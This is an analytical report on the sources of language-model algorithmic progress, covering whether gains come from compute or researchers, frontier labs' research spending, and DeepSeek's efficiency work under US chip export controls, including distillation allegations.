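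This result is consistent with the importance of the transformer, the largest change in design, because the 2019 recipe already used one. The two studies also measured different things. Gundlach's team kept the text the same and measured how well a network predicted it, so their results could not reflect improvements in data. Patel and Han tested answers to questions, where well-chosen text should help most.

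Data quality may matter less for large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small network has too little capacity to waste on junk, while a large one can absorb almost everything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on it many times, which works worse than training once on a larger, lower-quality collection. Forethought cites a study which found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until not filtering at all works best. Better data would then help most at small scale, unlike the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

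They also argue that compute savings are the wrong measure of much work on network design. As models and clusters grow, training becomes unstable and memory runs out, and many innovations exist to prevent these problems. Such innovations let developers use more compute than they otherwise could, but show no gain in a small experiment.

Some data progress depends on hardware because developers often train a small model on text that a larger model has written or scored, which is known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance and needed only 3% of its training compute. Epoch AI points out that most estimates count only the small model's compute. Counted that way, DistilBERT looks like a thirtyfold improvement in software, although it would have been impossible without the larger training run.

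The falling cost of matching GPT-2 gives a rough idea of how the causes combine. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later Karpathy's nanochat, a small open project, matched its performance for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* guesses that cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6, better learning methods 5, fuller use of the chips 2.5 and better data 8. Only the hardware factor is based on measured prices. If these guesses are roughly right, software improved about two and a half times as fast as hardware on a logarithmic scale, and better data was the largest part of the software gains.

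### Current estimates of software progress

Recent estimates, which combine the effects of better methods and better data, are high and uncertain. In his article for Epoch AI, Ho guessed that software now cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Published central estimates range from threefold to about 20-fold a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed fourfold.

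Much of the uncertainty arises because few models have known training compute. One common method picks a level of performance and tracks the least compute that reaches it. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this means a fivefold gain every month, or about 240 million-fold a year. A steadier comparison pairs GPT-3 with a 2025 open model from OpenAI that used the same training compute but scored much higher on a test of general knowledge. This comparison suggests a two- to fivefold gain each year.

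Ho doubts that network design can explain his estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs do not look that different. He thinks better data and scale-dependence both play a part. Data is probably the better explanation for the most recent gains, because models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute.

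Some estimates may also count hardware progress twice. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then moves to a larger cluster where they are only 40% busy, and its engineers bring the figure back to 60%. The company could fairly call this a 1.5-fold software gain. But an analyst who multiplies that gain by the growth in the number of chips will overstate the total, because counting chips already treats them as equally busy before and after the move. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that Amodei's figure may include gains of this kind. Excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, the post estimates the gain from better learning methods at less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.

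### Did progress need scale?

If most past progress was scale-dependent, algorithmic progress might stall whenever compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, C = min(A, T) · T. With training compute T fixed at 10, raising the quality of methods A from 5 to 10 doubles capability C from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing, because capability cannot exceed T², or 100. Under the conventional formula, C = A · T, the same improvement would raise capability from 100 to 10,000. In the extreme model, even a sudden large improvement in methods from automated research would achieve little until developers had more compute.

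They doubt this would last, since researchers may have looked for large-scale methods only because compute was growing, which economists call directed technical change. University groups, which have little compute, already put some effort into getting more from small training runs. If leading companies faced a lasting limit on compute, they might do the same with far more people.

The experiments described above can't rule this out. Gundlach's team tested changes that had become standard in large models, so methods that help only small ones were unlikely to be included. Four changes gave a small transformer only a 1.33-fold gain, but a determined search for small-scale methods might have found more.

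Large scale also contributed differently to the two main cases. The transformer was already about eight times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP, far below the compute of 2017, so its inventors did not need unusually large machines to see that it worked. Later growth in compute made it more valuable. The Chinchilla correction gave almost no benefit at 10^20 FLOP, so a careful researcher limited to that scale would have had little reason to look for it. In that case, growth in compute made the discovery itself more likely, which also gives companies a reason to use compute for large experiments.

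Forethought extends this second effect to methods in general. As compute grows, even a clumsy version of a scale-dependent method beats a well-tuned older one, so finding the new method takes less skill. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might then beat an LSTM 100-fold. On this view, researchers would eventually have found something like the transformer as compute grew, whoever was working on it. If compute stopped growing for a long time, researchers would be limited to methods they can recognise at the scale they have, and nobody knows how many of those remain undiscovered.

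## Frontier AI companies: researchers against computing power

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable language models. Like Stockfish's developers, they need researchers to come up with ideas and compute to test them, but they can buy more of both. Hanson's guess that cheap hardware drives better algorithms can be right only if compute is scarcer than researchers at least some of the time.

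### Growth in staff, compute and revenue

The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023, and that OpenAI grew from 375 in February to 770. Whitfill and colleagues use a figure of about 1.6-fold a year for OpenAI's staff growth over a longer period. OpenAI's headcount is uncertain, because since late 2023 market-research firms have counted about twice as many employees as press reports have. The totals also include salespeople, lawyers and managers, and outsiders don't know how the share doing research has changed.

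Spending on compute has risen faster. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) that this spending rose 3.8-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to the company's filing for its stock-market listing. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. These totals include compute used to answer customers' requests, so they are only a rough guide to spending on research compute.

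Revenue has kept pace. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first three months of 2026.

### Most research compute goes on experiments

Only a small part of a company's research compute trains the models it releases. Journalists obtained figures showing that OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users in 2024. The figures also included $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed the period was two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024. Because nobody outside the company knows how it separates training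 from research, Epoch AI added the two amounts to get $5 billion.

Epoch AI then estimated the cost of OpenAI's final training runs, the ones that produced its released models. The most expensive was GPT-4.5's, at roughly $400 million. That figure comes from the middle of Epoch AI's assumed ranges of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. All the final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the $5 billion. The rest went to experiments of various sizes, generating artificial training text, and models that OpenAI never released.

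Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu divided each model's training FLOP by the speed its chips probably achieved, then multiplied the resulting hours by a rental price.

| | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
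|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, close to those of the other two. The shares also measure spending rather than FLOP. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run, so experiments account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending.

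These companies clearly value experiments highly, but that doesn't mean compute is the main limit on their progress. A company that spends sensibly keeps adding chips and people until another dollar spent on either brings the same return, so it could spend heavily on compute and still need researchers just as much.

### Why the trends fit every explanation

If staff and compute both grow at steady rates, their growth can't show how much each contributed. Suppose research effort combines them with σ = 1, and call compute's weight γ. The research equation then gives

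r = g_A / (γ · g_K + (1 − γ) · g_L)

where g_A, g_K and g_L are the growth rates of algorithmic efficiency, compute and staff. For OpenAI since the release of ChatGPT, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, and they take algorithmic efficiency to have grown threefold. Any value of γ fits these figures exactly if r takes the value in the second column. The last column gives the long-run rate of algorithmic progress if compute stopped growing and staff growth continued.

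| Weight of compute (γ) | r that fits the past | Algorithmic progress without compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 3.0-fold a year |
| 0.4 | 1.07 | 1.7-fold a year |
| 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.3-fold a year |
| 1 | 0.85 | none |

So the same history is consistent with both no slowdown and a complete stop. More years of data would not distinguish between them as long as both inputs kept growing at steady rates.

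Progress also causes growth in the inputs, because revenue from a successful model pays for more staff and chips, and this makes the inputs' effect on progress harder to measure. Outside ideas may also contribute to progress over time. Companies take up ideas from universities and from each other, and Epoch AI points out that researchers and ideas move in both directions between organisations with much compute and those with little. If outside ideas arrive at a steady rate, a company's algorithms will improve every year, and the improvement will appear to come from its own growing inputs.

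Headcount has also become a poorer measure of labour. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month. These agents do some of researchers' work but run on chips, so the same spending counts partly as labour and partly as compute.

### Reading substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu used prices to estimate σ. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so companies should have bought much more compute per employee if σ is high and hardly changed their mix if it is low. If each company chooses the cheapest mix that produces a given amount of research effort, then

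ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is a researcher's pay, p is the price of compute, and σ is the slope of the line.

They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a market-research firm. Pay came from company accounts where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and visa records. They measured the price of compute by the rental price of the chips each company was probably using. They gave each company its own constant so lasting differences between companies would not affect the slope.

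This gave σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, the two inputs would be strong substitutes, and compute per employee would rise sixfold when pay doubles relative to the price of compute.

Whitfill and Wu then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current model. That size keeps growing, so a given amount of compute pays for fewer and fewer such experiments. They replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, E = x · K/T, where T is training compute. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run a thousandth of the full size is informative enough, x is 1,000. Better algorithms don't raise E, because they make experiments and the final run more efficient by the same proportion. The equation gains one term:

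ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + (1 − σ) · ln(T) + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, which rises to 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, researchers and experiments work only in fixed proportions, so hiring more researchers without running more large experiments adds nothing.

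People and compute can look like substitutes or complements in the same company, depending on whether the unit of compute is a FLOP or a large experiment. In a made-up example, a company's compute grows fivefold a year, its staff doubles, pay stays flat, and a dollar buys 1.43 times as much compute each year. Compute per employee rises 2.5-fold while wages rise 1.43-fold relative to the price of compute, so σ = ln 2.5 / ln 1.43, or about 2.6. But if training runs also grow fivefold, the company can run only as many frontier-sized experiments as before, and each costs 3.5 times as much. The number of experiments per employee halves, so σ = ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55.

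The estimate of −0.10 is lower than this example suggests, probably because Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for individual companies. The Information reported a 1:3 ratio of research to training compute at OpenAI in 2024, apparently the $1 billion and $3 billion above, so they set K to one third of T for every company in every year. As they acknowledge in a footnote, this treats the number of frontier experiments as constant. It also puts the same series on both sides of the second equation. Training compute cancels out, and the estimate of σ then depends only on whether companies employed fewer people when pay was high relative to the price of compute, given the size of their training runs. The estimate is therefore very weak evidence about experiments. The shared series also helps to explain why the equation seems to account for 98% of the variation in the data.

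The assumed ratio of one third conflicts with Epoch AI's later figures, which Wu helped to produce. In those figures, spending on everything except final runs was about nine times the cost of the final runs at OpenAI, seven times at Z.ai and three and a half times at MiniMax. An error of the same factor every year would only change the constants, but a ratio that changes over time would bias both estimates, and it probably has changed. OpenAI used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, but Epoch AI found that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. If research compute has grown faster than training compute, the two estimates are even further apart, by the same arithmetic as for the made-up company.

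Whitfill and Wu also varied the companies, the years and the way they measured pay and prices. The estimates using FLOP ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, and those using frontier experiments from −0.77 to 0.13. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, unlike the rest of its group, and it came only from a different way of calculating the price of compute. The estimate using FLOP has better data behind it, but adding training compute to a correct equation should not have changed the slope, and here it changed the answer completely.

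A more basic problem is that the method assumes companies bought more compute because it was cheap. They were mostly scaling up because larger models worked better and investors would pay for them, and prices happened to be falling at the same time. Neither number is a good basis for a forecast, but the exercise does show that what matters most is how large an experiment has to be before researchers can trust it.

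### A forecast with only one research input

By contrast, Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which researchers play no part. They measure capability by the time horizon, a metric from the evaluation group METR. It is the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while OpenAI's compute for research and training grew at a steady rate.

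Time horizon depends on effective compute, so it rises with training compute and with algorithmic efficiency, which in this model grows r times as fast as experimental compute. If experimental and training compute grow at the same rate g, then

growth in time horizon = s · (1 + r) · g

where s is the percentage rise in time horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues put s at about 0.45. If s and r are both constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of capability. In 2025 OpenAI expected its own spending on compute to grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, agents would reach a time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029, and the same horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years late.

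A test of one part of this used Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, two families of open models. Within each family, the methods are nearly the same while training compute varies. Time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, across about four orders of magnitude, though the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. This supports a roughly constant s. It is not evidence about r or about what produces better algorithms, because the algorithms barely changed within a family.

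Proportionality therefore follows from leaving researchers out. If staff were instead the only input to algorithmic progress, and algorithms and compute had each contributed half of past capability growth, halving the growth of compute would leave algorithmic progress unchanged and slow capability growth by only a quarter. The record from 2019 to 2025 would look the same whether algorithmic progress depended on compute or on staff. Whitfill and colleagues state openly that they leave researchers out, and add that this assumption rules out AI progress that accelerates through better software alone.

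In their version with staff, halving compute growth would slow capability growth by about 45%. They took labour's weight of two thirds from Ho and Whitfill, but in that paper two thirds is the weight of compute. Correcting the weights raises the slowdown to about 47%. The change is small because training compute also raises capability directly. The correction matters more for algorithmic progress alone. If staff and compute had been growing at the same rate, algorithmic progress would slow by a third with the correct weights, rather than by a sixth with the reversed ones.

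### What a tenth of the compute would cost

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated more directly that researchers working on AI capabilities would be about 2.5 times slower with a tenth of the compute, after they had adapted to having less. He based this on his own guesses and the answers to some poll questions.

If σ = 1, effort is proportional to compute raised to the power γ. Cutting compute to a tenth therefore divides effort by 10^γ. Setting this equal to 2.5 gives γ = log₁₀ 2.5, or about 0.4. If the two exponents sum to 1, labour's exponent is about 0.6. Greenblatt assumed that compute was growing fourfold a year and the labour input 1.6-fold. He put headcount growth at about threefold, then reduced it to twofold because newer employees were less productive on average, and to 1.6-fold to allow for duplicated work.

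Research effort then grows by a factor of 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3 a year. On a logarithmic scale, compute contributes 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.55 and labour 0.6 × ln 1.6 = 0.28. Compute therefore accounts for about two thirds of the growth despite its smaller weight, because it has grown much faster than labour. If labour had grown 2.5-fold, the two would have contributed equally.

Other ways of finding the weight give very different answers. If σ is 1 and companies spend sensibly, compute's weight equals its share of research spending. Epoch AI has collected figures on that spending for 2025. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.9 billion on staff and other costs, so compute's share was at least 59%. Compute made up 75% of combined research compute and staff costs at MiniMax and 72% at Z.ai. These shares are close to the 0.67 that Ho and Whitfill used.

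In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) apply the same logic to American research and development firms in general, where payroll takes about 80% of the value they produce, and get 0.2. They use this to explain why AI papers and patents have doubled about every ten years while compute doubled every two. But the typical research firm owns few AI chips. Papers and patents are also a poor measure of algorithmic efficiency, and the paper's own index of machine-learning benchmark scores has doubled every two and a half to three years.

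| Source of the weight | Weight of compute | Compute's share of effort growth if labour grows 1.6-fold | If labour grows 2.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll at American research firms | 0.2 | 42% | 27% |
| Greenblatt's tenfold cut | 0.4 | 66% | 50% |
| Spending at AI companies | 0.67 | 86% | 75% |

The weight also depends on σ being 1. If σ isn't 1, knowing the exact effect of a tenfold cut in compute isn't enough to determine the effect of a tenfold increase. The next table sets the slowdown from a tenfold cut in compute at 2.5-fold in every row and uses Whitfill and Wu's formula to calculate the effect of a tenfold increase with the same number of researchers.

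| σ | Effort with a tenth of the compute | Effort with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 4.7 |

People who have worked with too few chips may have a good sense of how much a shortage hurts. Hardly anyone has worked with ten times as many chips and the same colleagues, so I would trust guesses about a cut more than guesses about an increase, which is what Hanson's idea concerns.

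### The compute behind past discoveries

Another approach is to estimate how much compute researchers needed to find the methods now in use. Half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue could still have been developed under a limit of eight H100 chips. At $2 per chip per hour, eight chips cost about $140,000 a year. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute outside its final training runs, which would have paid for about 32,000 such projects, far more than it had employees. A leading company pursuing discoveries of that size would run out of people long before it ran out of chips.

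Josephson (2025) worked with the team that ran the small language-model experiments described earlier, and in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* he draws the opposite conclusion from that work. He thinks that advances that help only at large scale account for perhaps 99% of the total compute saved. Nearly all of these advances are the transformer and methods derived from it. He concludes that companies with little compute will struggle to find and verify the most important advances.

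Josephson's evidence mostly concerns where a method is useful rather than where someone can discover it. One example is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, which had plenty of memory, and saw little benefit. It became valuable as models grew. Coming up with the idea and testing it took little compute, and only its value depended on scale. The transformer is also a poor example, because it already beat the older design in tiny models. The Chinchilla correction is better evidence for his view.

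Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He notes that algorithmic progress has not slowed, although the industry can now do fewer runs at the size of its largest models. Josephson replies that small experiments now use much more compute. An experiment on a few hundred H100s is small beside a training run like GPT-4's, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years ago, and probably enough to reveal most methods that depend on scale.

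If he is right, the size a useful experiment needs has grown more slowly than the largest models, so the number of useful experiments a company can run has risen. The version of Whitfill and Wu's model that counts only frontier-sized runs would then understate how well cognitive work can replace compute. Researchers could measure how fast the necessary size grows by testing a set of methods at many scales and recording the smallest scale at which the results correctly predict which method works best at the largest.

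### Proposed experiments

That is close to one of the experiments Ho and Whitfill proposed in 2025. They argued that statistics on company trends had given most of what they could, and that the next useful evidence would come from trials. They suggested three:

- training models with old and new methods on old and new data, to see how much software progress comes from data
- testing methods at small scale and then at large scale, to see how often the small result holds
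- giving researchers compute budgets at random and comparing how much they discover

Patel and Han have started on the first and Gundlach's team on the second, but with models far smaller than those at the leading companies, where the question matters most.

A trial that assigned compute budgets at random would bear most directly on whether people or chips limit progress, but no one seems to have published one. Whitfill and Wu said they planned randomised trials to estimate σ. Chance would decide who got more compute in such a trial, so compute would no longer be tied to money and staff.

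The trial would be hard to run well. Varying compute alone would give a result like Greenblatt's 2.5, which fits many values of σ, so the trial would need several budget sizes, including generous ones, and preferably teams of different sizes. Big discoveries are rare, so the comparison would need many teams or a long time. Ideas from teams with large budgets would reach those with small ones, because colleagues in the same company talk to each other. A trial lasting a few months would also miss slower adaptation, such as a team learning to look for methods that need less compute. Only a few companies have enough chips to run the trial near the frontier, and each would have to give some of its researchers less compute than it thinks they need.

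## DeepSeek: scarce chips and the speed at which ideas spread

Nobody has run a trial of compute budgets, but the case of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023, comes close. US officials limited the chips it could buy for reasons unrelated to its research, so its shortage was not a sign of failing models or dwindling money. DeepSeek was one of the four companies in Whitfill and Wu's data, but the rental price of a chip can't reflect a ban on selling it. The company also describes its methods in detail and releases its models' weights, the trained parameters, so outsiders can see what its engineers did with the chips they had.

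### What the export controls took away

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data exchange between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both limits. By spring 2023 Nvidia was selling Chinese customers a substitute, the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. On 17 October 2023 the department dropped the limit on data exchange and judged chips mainly by calculating speed, which ended sales of the H800. Nvidia's next substitute, the H20, had plenty of memory but only about 15% of an H100's peak speed. Officials required a licence for the H20 too in April 2025, but relented in July. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers.

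The shortage therefore grew. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 A100s before the first controls, and DeepSeek bought H800s while it could. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, many of them weaker versions. Meta had expected to own 350,000 H100s by the end of 2024. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the embargo on advanced chips was. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) still described DeepSeek as unable to buy the compute it needs.

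### What V3 did with a weaker chip

DeepSeek released V3, the model that made it well known among researchers, in December 2024. Meta had released its largest open model, Llama 3.1 405B, five months earlier. The figures below come from the two companies' technical reports, except for the last row, which estimates training compute using the usual approximation of six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words).

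| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | about 16,000 H100s |
| Chip-hours | 2.8 million | 30.8 million |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | 15.6 trillion tokens |
| Parameters active for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

The two models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, at 88.5% and 88.6%, and V3 did better on a set of graduate-level science questions, 59% to 51%. At $2 per chip-hour, V3's final training run alone cost $5.6 million, which newspapers often reported as the cost of the whole model. If DeepSeek, like OpenAI, spent ten times as much on research and training compute as on final runs, the total would be about $56 million.

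Most of the saving comes from using only some of the model's parameters for each token. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters in total. Each of its main layers contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which leaves some chips overloaded and others idle. To correct this, V3 lowers the scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones after each training step. The experts also sit on different chips, so tokens have to move between chips, which is a weakness of the H800. DeepSeek's engineers limited each token to experts on at most four servers and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic.

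DeepSeek's other main saving is in memory. A transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, and to avoid repeating work it keeps a list of numbers for every earlier token, called the key-value cache. With V3's dimensions, the original transformer design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. DeepSeek's method, multi-head latent attention, trains the model to compress that list into 576 numbers and expand them when needed, so the cache is 57 times smaller. Earlier methods saved memory by making many parts of the model share one list, which reduced accuracy somewhat. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, DeepSeek's method recovered most of that loss.

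The usual estimate is that mixture-of-experts designs give a twofold gain, but the same post puts the gain from V3's refined version at perhaps threefold. Other causes must then explain the remaining factor of about four to six in the comparison with Llama. Meta had also chosen a plainer design because it was easier to train.

### Later models

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the larger version, V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, and can process a million tokens at once. With that much text, the key-value cache becomes the largest demand on hardware, so V4 compresses it in two ways. Some layers merge every few tokens into one entry, and each new token reads only the entries that a quick scoring step ranks highest. If four tokens made one entry and each new token read 1,000 entries, a million tokens would shrink to 250,000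 entries, and each new token would read 0.4% of them. Other layers merge far more tokens into each entry and read all the entries. Both kinds of layer keep the most recent tokens uncompressed, since those usually matter most. At a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token and 10% as much cache as V3.2, the previous model.

V4 also drops V3's limit on how many servers a token can be sent to. Instead, the software splits the experts into waves, so a chip calculates with one wave while the data for the next are arriving. This made running the model 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. The engineers calculated that V4-Pro avoids delays from data exchange when a chip has one gigabyte per second of bandwidth for about every 6.1 trillion operations per second. They advise chip designers to aim for such a balance, because bandwidth beyond it is mostly wasted.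 They also store most of the expert parameters as 4-bit numbers, which saves memory now but speeds up no calculation on current chips. Future chips could in theory gain a third in speed from this format, so the algorithm designers are making some choices for machines that do not exist yet.

V4.1-Flash followed in September. According to DeepSeek (2026), it uses 8 billion active parameters to read text and 16 billion to write it, and its cache needs a quarter of the fast memory that the previous generation's did. The company found the model good enough to start withdrawing V4-Pro, which uses about three times as many active parameters when writing. Early outside tests were less favorable, and Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, describes better performance for the price but no clear lead in ability. TechNode (2026) reports in *DeepSeek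 releases V4.1 Flash-1017 with stronger coding and agent capabilities* that an update on 17 October improved the model's coding and reasoning.

### How much of this was a response to scarcity

The work on data exchange was clearly a response to scarce chips, at least in V3, because it addressed the one respect in which the H800 was worse than the H100. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, DeepSeek also cited "constraints in high-end compute capacity" to explain why it charged up to 12 times as much for V4 Pro as for V4 Flash. It expected Pro's price to fall sharply once Huawei delivered more machines.

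The case that scarcity drove DeepSeek's innovations is weaker for the two largest savings, mixture-of-experts and a smaller cache. Google researchers built very large mixture-of-experts models in 2020 and 2021, when Google had as many chips as anyone. A smaller cache lowers the cost of serving users whether or not chips are scarce, and DeepSeek introduced its compression in May 2024 in a model it sold largely on price. Leading US companies may well have equivalent methods that they have never described. Scarcity probably led DeepSeek to put more of its people on efficiency, as the theory of directed technical change predicts, but we can't observe what it would have done without chip restrictions.

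Many of the ideas also came from other groups, including V4's training rule (Muon) and its wider connections between layers. The chip shortage limited DeepSeek's own experiments, but the company could still read about experiments done elsewhere.

V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, so the same formula as before gives about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is roughly three times the compute V3 used 16 months earlier, or growth of about 2.3-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models. The calculation leaves out later reinforcement learning, which may have used a lot of compute.

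DeepSeek is now turning to Huawei for more compute. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Huawei's processors to train V4, but Huawei said they did part of the training of the smaller Flash model, according to a Reuters report in The Daily Star. In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chips worked well for running models but still struggled with training them. Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*).

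### The gap in late 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies the first day a publicly available closed model matched each important open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

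Other measurements give longer gaps. DeepSeek's engineers placed V4-Pro three to six months behind the leading models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the same model in April and placed it about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open model in cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
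|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry | Best open model, cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models against US ones, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |

Part of the disagreement comes from timing. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November and grew by a day every day after that, so measuring on release day gives the smallest figure. The choice of tests matters too. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against judging several years of models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark reflects the period when it was written. They add that hardly anybody used DeepSeek's R1 for paid work, although it had matched a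 leading model's scores. All these figures compare only public models, and the leading companies have better ones that they have not released.

The eight-month gap runs from August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, to April 2026. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and that GPT-5 used about a fifth of that, or 10^26. V4-Pro's main training run would then have needed about a tenth of GPT-5's compute for similar ability. If software progress cuts compute needs threefold a year, eight months accounts for a factor of 2.1; at tenfold a year, it accounts for a factor of 4.6. The remaining factor of two to five must come from something else, possibly uncounted reinforcement learning or compute that other companies paid for.

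### Distillation as a rival explanation

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, lets the new model benefit from the compute used to train the first. It can take very little compute itself. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, took an open model from Alibaba and trained it on 1,000 questions with worked answers that a Google model had written. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.

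OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In the version of the R1 paper that *Nature* published that September, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web text used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said this was not deliberate. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax.

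DeepSeek's share is small. Even at 10,000 tokens each, its 150,000 exchanges come to 1.5 billion tokens, under 0.005% of V4-Pro's training text. They could still matter, because *s1* showed that a thousand well-chosen examples were enough to draw out an ability that a model had mostly learned already.

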